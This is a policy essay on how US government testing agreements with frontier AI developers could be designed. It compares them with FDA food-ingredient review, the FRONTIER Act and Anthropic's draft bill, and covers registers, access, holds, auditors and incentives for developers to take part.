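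The features that make the food system reassuring apply less well to AI. Hundreds of companies sought FDA letters because their customers wanted them, but AI customers have less reason to ask whether a model could harm other people. Selling during review is tolerable for many ingredients, but it would be reckless if a model could do serious damage in its first week. The FDA can later act against an ingredient it never reviewed because of a legal prohibition that has no equivalent in American law on AI.

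The number of submissions is also a much weaker argument for keeping review voluntary with AI models than with food ingredients. The FDA had reason to fear thousands of compulsory notices, many about harmless ingredients. A rule limited to the most capable models would bring in a small fraction of that number. But testing a model takes far more work than reading a notice, and CAISI would need a much larger budget to do it well.

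## Which terms do AI testing agreements need?

The idea of regulating AI as the FDA regulates medicines predates CAISI's first testing agreements. In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA's oversight of drugs and medical devices. It argued that developers should have to show their most capable models are safe, and that industry fees should help fund a regulator that can examine the evidence itself. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought an approval system would suit frontier AI badly if applied without adaptation, because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, and several companies may help build and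 deploy one system. They hoped better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation would ease some of these problems.

A testing agreement can require much less than approval. Developers would still decide when to release a model, except during a limited period after a serious finding. But they could no longer hide that they had skipped a test or withdrawn from one.

### Choosing the models and listing them

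The tester should decide which models to examine. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but only after its developer has asked. A better clause would require developers to tell CAISI about every model they train using more than a set amount of computing, and to allow a short screening test. CAISI would then pick the models that need a full test. This would use staff time on models that turn out to be harmless. It would also let officials single out a company they dislike, a fair worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Written reasons and a right of appeal would help prevent this, and being picked would lead only to a test.

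The main AI safety bill before Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model by computing power alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, a model as dangerous as today's could fall below the threshold, and officials would have no power to include it.

CAISI should also keep a public register of the frontier models it has and has not tested. Unlike the FDA's inventory, the register could include models that skipped review, because AI developers are few and announce their releases. Each entry would give the version, the dates of access, the risks tested and whether the model was tested, partly tested or untested.

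The register would cost little to run. Developers might object that it would expose unannounced products, but CAISI could publish each entry on the day the model is released, or after six months if it never is. It is harder to stop customers from reading "tested" as "approved", as some do with the FDA's no-questions letters, and a plain disclaimer would only partly help. Still, customers who misread the register are no worse informed than those who have only the developer's word. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large developers, not models. But it would also require developers to report publicly, with each new model, how far they had used outside assessors, and CAISI could build much of its register from those reports.

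### Enough access, and a new test when the model changes

The executive order sets no minimum period of access. An agreement should guarantee at least 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company gets the model, and should cover both the version intended for release and one with its safeguards off. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release, which was long enough to find one kind of weakness and check the fix. A 30-day minimum would have delayed that release by eight days, and such a delay would hurt developers competing to launch first.

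Developers could also object that a thief would want a copy without safeguards, and that UK AISI's July exercise with Mythos 5 harmed outsiders. Those are good reasons to test on the developer's own computers or in a sealed government facility, with no internet access. They don't justify testing only the filtered version, since attackers may get round the filters. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could impose security rules on assessors, but the assessor's report would have to describe any material limit on access. A testing agreement could include the same terms, and the register would then list a model as only partly tested if its developer had refused access without safeguards.

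A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. The agreement should list the changes that require notice and a short new test, such as substantial further training, new tools, looser rules on what the model refuses, or the release of the weights. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a new feature. Under that definition, further training that made the model much better at hacking might not count if the product otherwise stayed the same. The Commerce Department would write more detailed criteria, which could perhaps close this gap.

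Retesting would be the most burdensome term, because developers update their models constantly. They could reasonably say that waiting for a test would delay urgent security fixes. The agreement should exempt changes that only tighten safeguards from retesting, and let a developer install an emergency fix and have it tested afterwards.

### Withdrawals and second looks

If a developer ends a test early, CAISI should record the date, the developer's reason and any open questions, and the register should list the model as untested. Otherwise a developer could quit after poor early results and still advertise a government test. The FDA's proposed rule likewise would not count a withdrawn GRAS notice or, as Gibson Dunn notes, one that the FDA stopped evaluating of its own accord. Treating AI developers the same way when the tester stops would be unfair, because a short-staffed tester could leave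 a willing developer's model untested. The record should therefore show who stopped the test.

This clause would cost almost nothing to administer, but it might deter some developers from testing at all, because a company that never starts a test has no embarrassing record of leaving one. The register reduces that advantage by marking the model untested in both cases, but only the entry for an abandoned test would mention an unresolved finding. A company that expects testing to find problems would still rather not start, so the agreement has to let CAISI choose the models.

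CAISI also needs the power to reopen a result. Testers may develop better methods, or criminals may show that a model can do something the tests missed. The agreement should continue CAISI's access after release and let it change the register entry, much as the FDA proposes to rescind no-questions letters. Business customers would be less certain about a model they had built products on. To limit this, the agreement should require CAISI to name the new evidence before reopening a test and to leave the earlier result visible. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers. Their assessors would have seven days to report that a favourable finding no longer held, and Commerce could order a new assessment at any time.

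### Who judges, and what the public reads

CAISI should publish a one-page result for every completed test and put the methods and dangerous details in a confidential annex for the developer and cleared officials. The page would state what access the testers had, what level of risk they found in each area, and whether the developer had fixed the problems.

A one-page result would still show criminals which models are good at hacking, though it would add little to OpenAI's own announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" level. CAISI could delay publishing any part about a flaw that was still open. Preparing two versions of each report takes some staff time, and officials might hide embarrassing findings in the annex. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this risk. Developers would publish a redacted assessment with a justification for each redaction, and federal or state law officers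 could ask Commerce to review any redaction that seemed too broad.

Private auditors need a different safeguard, because a company that hires its own can choose a lenient one. CAISI could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw three names every few years, and let the developer pick one. Developers would have to explain their systems to a new team each time. Very few organisations have the skills in 2026, so a draw might also send developers a weak auditor. CAISI should start with a short list and let auditors subcontract specialised work, as the FRONTIER Act would.

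Under that bill, the largest developers would choose their own assessors from those Commerce had licensed. Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a strong reason not to be lenient. But the bill would also protect them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for careless work.

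### Consequences and capacity

None of the announced US terms sets a consequence for a bad result. In a voluntary agreement, the developer could promise to hold release after a serious finding until testers had checked a fix, or for 45 days at most. A developer with no test result could not call its model government-tested or sell it to federal agencies.

A mistaken finding could do a developer serious harm, since 45 days is a long time in this market. The developer might well object that the hold amounts to a licensing system without a statute or a hearing. But it would have consented to the hold, the finding would be in writing, and the company could release the model once the hold expired, with the unresolved finding on the register.

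All of this depends on having enough testers. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements released six models a year, and each model needed a first test and two retests, CAISI would have to run 90 tests a year. It has been completing about 24. At its present cost per test, 90 would cost around $56 million a year, compared with its current $15 million. That is not far below the Federation of American Scientists' lower estimate of $67 million for an enlarged centre, and more thorough tests would cost more.

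David Sacks has warned that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) reports his view that models would wait in line for testing and approval while China imposed no such constraint. The worry about queues is sound, and a deadline would address most of it. If CAISI had not finished testing after 30 days and one short extension, the developer could release the model, and the register would record that CAISI had run out of time. A deadline would not resolve Sacks's concern about China, but delaying a handful of models by a few weeks would be a small handicap.

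### What a contract can do, and what needs a statute

| Term | What an agreement can supply | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Tester chooses the models | Binds developers that sign | Reaching developers that refuse to sign |
| Public register | Entries for tested models, plus others that developers announce | Reports on models used only inside a company |
| Minimum access, safeguards off | The number of days and the versions | Access to an unwilling developer's model |
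| Retesting | A list of changes that require notice | Penalties for concealing a change |
| Recorded withdrawal | The developer's advance consent to publication | Nothing essential |
| Public result and annex | Format and timing | Firm protection of the annex from records requests |
| Auditor selection | Nomination by CAISI | Licensing, and a ban on unlicensed auditors |
| Reopening a result | Continued access after release | Access after a developer has left |
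| Consequences | A temporary hold | Fines, and orders to suspend a model |
| Staff and deadlines | The timetable | Money from Congress, or compulsory fees |

The disclosure terms need little more than signatures. The obstacle is policy, since the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The government could also publish the agreements themselves, so outsiders would notice if a renegotiation removed a term.

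An agreement can't bind a company that refuses to sign it. It is also hard to enforce against one that signs and then breaches it, because a court may be slow to stop a product launch over a contract, and the government would struggle to prove a financial loss.

### A developer that leaves on day 12

On day 1, a hypothetical company, Tamarack, gives CAISI a new model with its safeguards off. On day 10, the testers find that the model can take over a well-secured company network without help. Tamarack ends their access on day 12 and releases the model to the public on day 20.

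Under the present US terms, CAISI would tell Tamarack its findings and might tell other agencies. Tamarack could withdraw from testing without any public record and still advertise a government test on day 20. One sentence about CAISI in its published report might satisfy California's SB 53. The executive order would not prevent this either, since 12 days of access falls within "up to 30 days".

Officials who knew of the finding could still ask Tamarack to limit the launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, or use export controls, as they did with Fable 5. Either might work. But the decision would depend on who was in office and what they thought of Tamarack, and the public might never learn the reason.

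Under the proposed agreement, the finding on day 10 would start a hold that could last until day 55, and Tamarack's withdrawal on day 12 would not cancel it. CAISI would record the withdrawal, the reason for it and the open finding. If Tamarack launched on day 20, it would breach its contract, and CAISI would have had eight days since the withdrawal to ask a court to intervene. The register entry would become public on launch day, so hospitals and power companies would know that testers had found a serious cyber capability that nobody had shown to be under control. Federal agencies could not buy the model. If a statute required these terms, the launch would also be illegal.

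If Tamarack were more cooperative, it would stay in the test. In autumn 2026 OpenAI took a week to correct the weakness that SecureBio had reported, and SecureBio took another week to check the correction. At that pace Tamarack would have a verified fix on day 24 and could release the model on day 31, after the minimum period. The terms would have delayed the release by 11 days, though a harder fix could take much longer.

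### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was referred to two House committees that day. The bill will lapse in early January if Congress has not passed it.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company then turned its proposals into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the bill already before Congress.

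| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Need a licence from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, by order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Harm that justifies blocking | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Can officials set standards for assessors? | Yes, by regulation | No |
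| State frontier AI laws | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main criticisms of Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the draft, a court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Hashim does say that the draft has better provisions than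 the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which came from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects its central point. He argues that the government has to be able to take a model down first and debate the decision afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

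Tamarack's case favours Mowshowitz's view. Under either bill, an assessor that judged the risk imminent would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, so by day 13. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Commerce would then have to make the case to a court itself, with a week left before the launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could instead issue a provisional order on day 13 that would last until day 58. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would need a written finding, expire after 90 days and require a fresh finding for each renewal. Tamarack could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

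These limits matter because a secretary could misuse the power against a company that had been in a dispute with the government. Anthropic has more reason than most to fear that. But officials have already restricted models without any such procedure. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only federal route for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still cite another reason.

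The fine for breaking an emergency order could be up to $10 million a day. The smallest company in the bill's top tier would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day, less than half the maximum fine.

However, the FRONTIER Act has a large gap because it does not require a test of each model before release, or give government testers a right to one. The bill's assessors would examine a developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls, and report at least every six months. Tamarack's model might therefore have reached the public without anyone discovering its cyber capability. The full assessment also applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For those companies, the bill is fairly strong, because it covers models used only internally, and a developer that refused an assessor access could face fines of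 up to $1 million a day. Developers of any size would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted.

Critics on the opposite side from Sacks also find the override of state laws premature. The sponsors' June draft would have overridden those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while their summary of the July bill gives no time limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related complaint, that a framework proposed by OpenAI specified the override much more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress overrides state laws before these are in place, developers could face fewer duties than they do now for a year or more.

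On 30 November, Amodei again urged Congress to regulate AI, in a letter proposing five kinds of regulation for all frontier developers. He also used the letter to advertise that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of them, as Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### Rewards for taking part

Until Congress requires testing, the government has to persuade developers to sign testing agreements. Food companies notify the FDA mainly because their customers want to see its response letter, and AI developers need a similar incentive.

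Government purchasing is the easiest reward to arrange. Agencies could buy only models with a complete entry in the register, much as some state feed officials accept only ingredients that the FDA has reviewed. The administration could do much of this through purchasing rules. This requirement would have little effect on developers with few federal customers, and agencies might exempt models they badly wanted. It could also become another way to punish a company for unrelated disagreements, so eligibility should depend only on whether the test was complete.

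Liability protection would interest more developers in testing, but it needs a statute and could easily be too broad. Congress could tell courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it completed the test, fixed what the testers found and reported later changes. A victim could rebut the presumption, and a developer that concealed evidence would lose it. The protection should cover only the risks that CAISI tested, since a clean result on hacking is no evidence about biological weapons. Full immunity would be a mistake because it would give developers little reason to look for dangers the testers had missed.

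Insurers could take the place of the demanding customers that AI lacks, because they would have to pay the victims if strangers misused a model. They could charge more for an untested model or refuse to cover it. But insurers have very little data on AI disasters, and they would probably exclude or cap the largest losses. Insurance is therefore more promising for break-ins and fraud than for catastrophes.

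### Cooperation, small firms and antitrust

Developers now show CAISI unfinished work partly because it can't punish them. If every finding could lead to a hold and a public entry, they might share less and dispute more findings. CAISI could get around this by copying the FDA's informal meetings with companies that have not yet filed a GRAS notice. It could offer private, informal tests of early versions and keep the formal terms for the model that the developer means to release. A developer that got poor results in an informal test could still skip the formal one, but the register would then show its model as untested.

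Anthropic's critics have accused it of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, Axios reported. Compliance is easier for companies that already have lawyers and security teams. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with duties that grow with the developer's size, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes as focusing oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". That protects small firms but exempts a small firm with a dangerous model from the most thorough assessment. It would be better to select models for testing by what they can do and scale the cost to the company's size. If the government paid for the test and supplied the secure computers, testing would mainly take up a small developer's time.

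Antitrust law is a problem for some safety cooperation but not for most testing. Felstead (2026) wrote *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products looks a lot like such an agreement, whatever the motive.

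A testing agreement carries less antitrust risk because each developer signs separately with the government and decides for itself when to release a model. The risk would return if developers negotiated among themselves how long to hold models before release, or if testers told one company about another's launch date. CAISI should therefore write the standard terms itself, after public comment, and keep each company's plans confidential from the others. Developers could still share information about vulnerabilities and test methods, as long as they left out prices and release dates. A statute requiring the hold would remove most of the remaining doubt, because a company that waits to comply with the law has not made an agreement with its rivals. A joint pause among developers would probably need an exemption from Congress.
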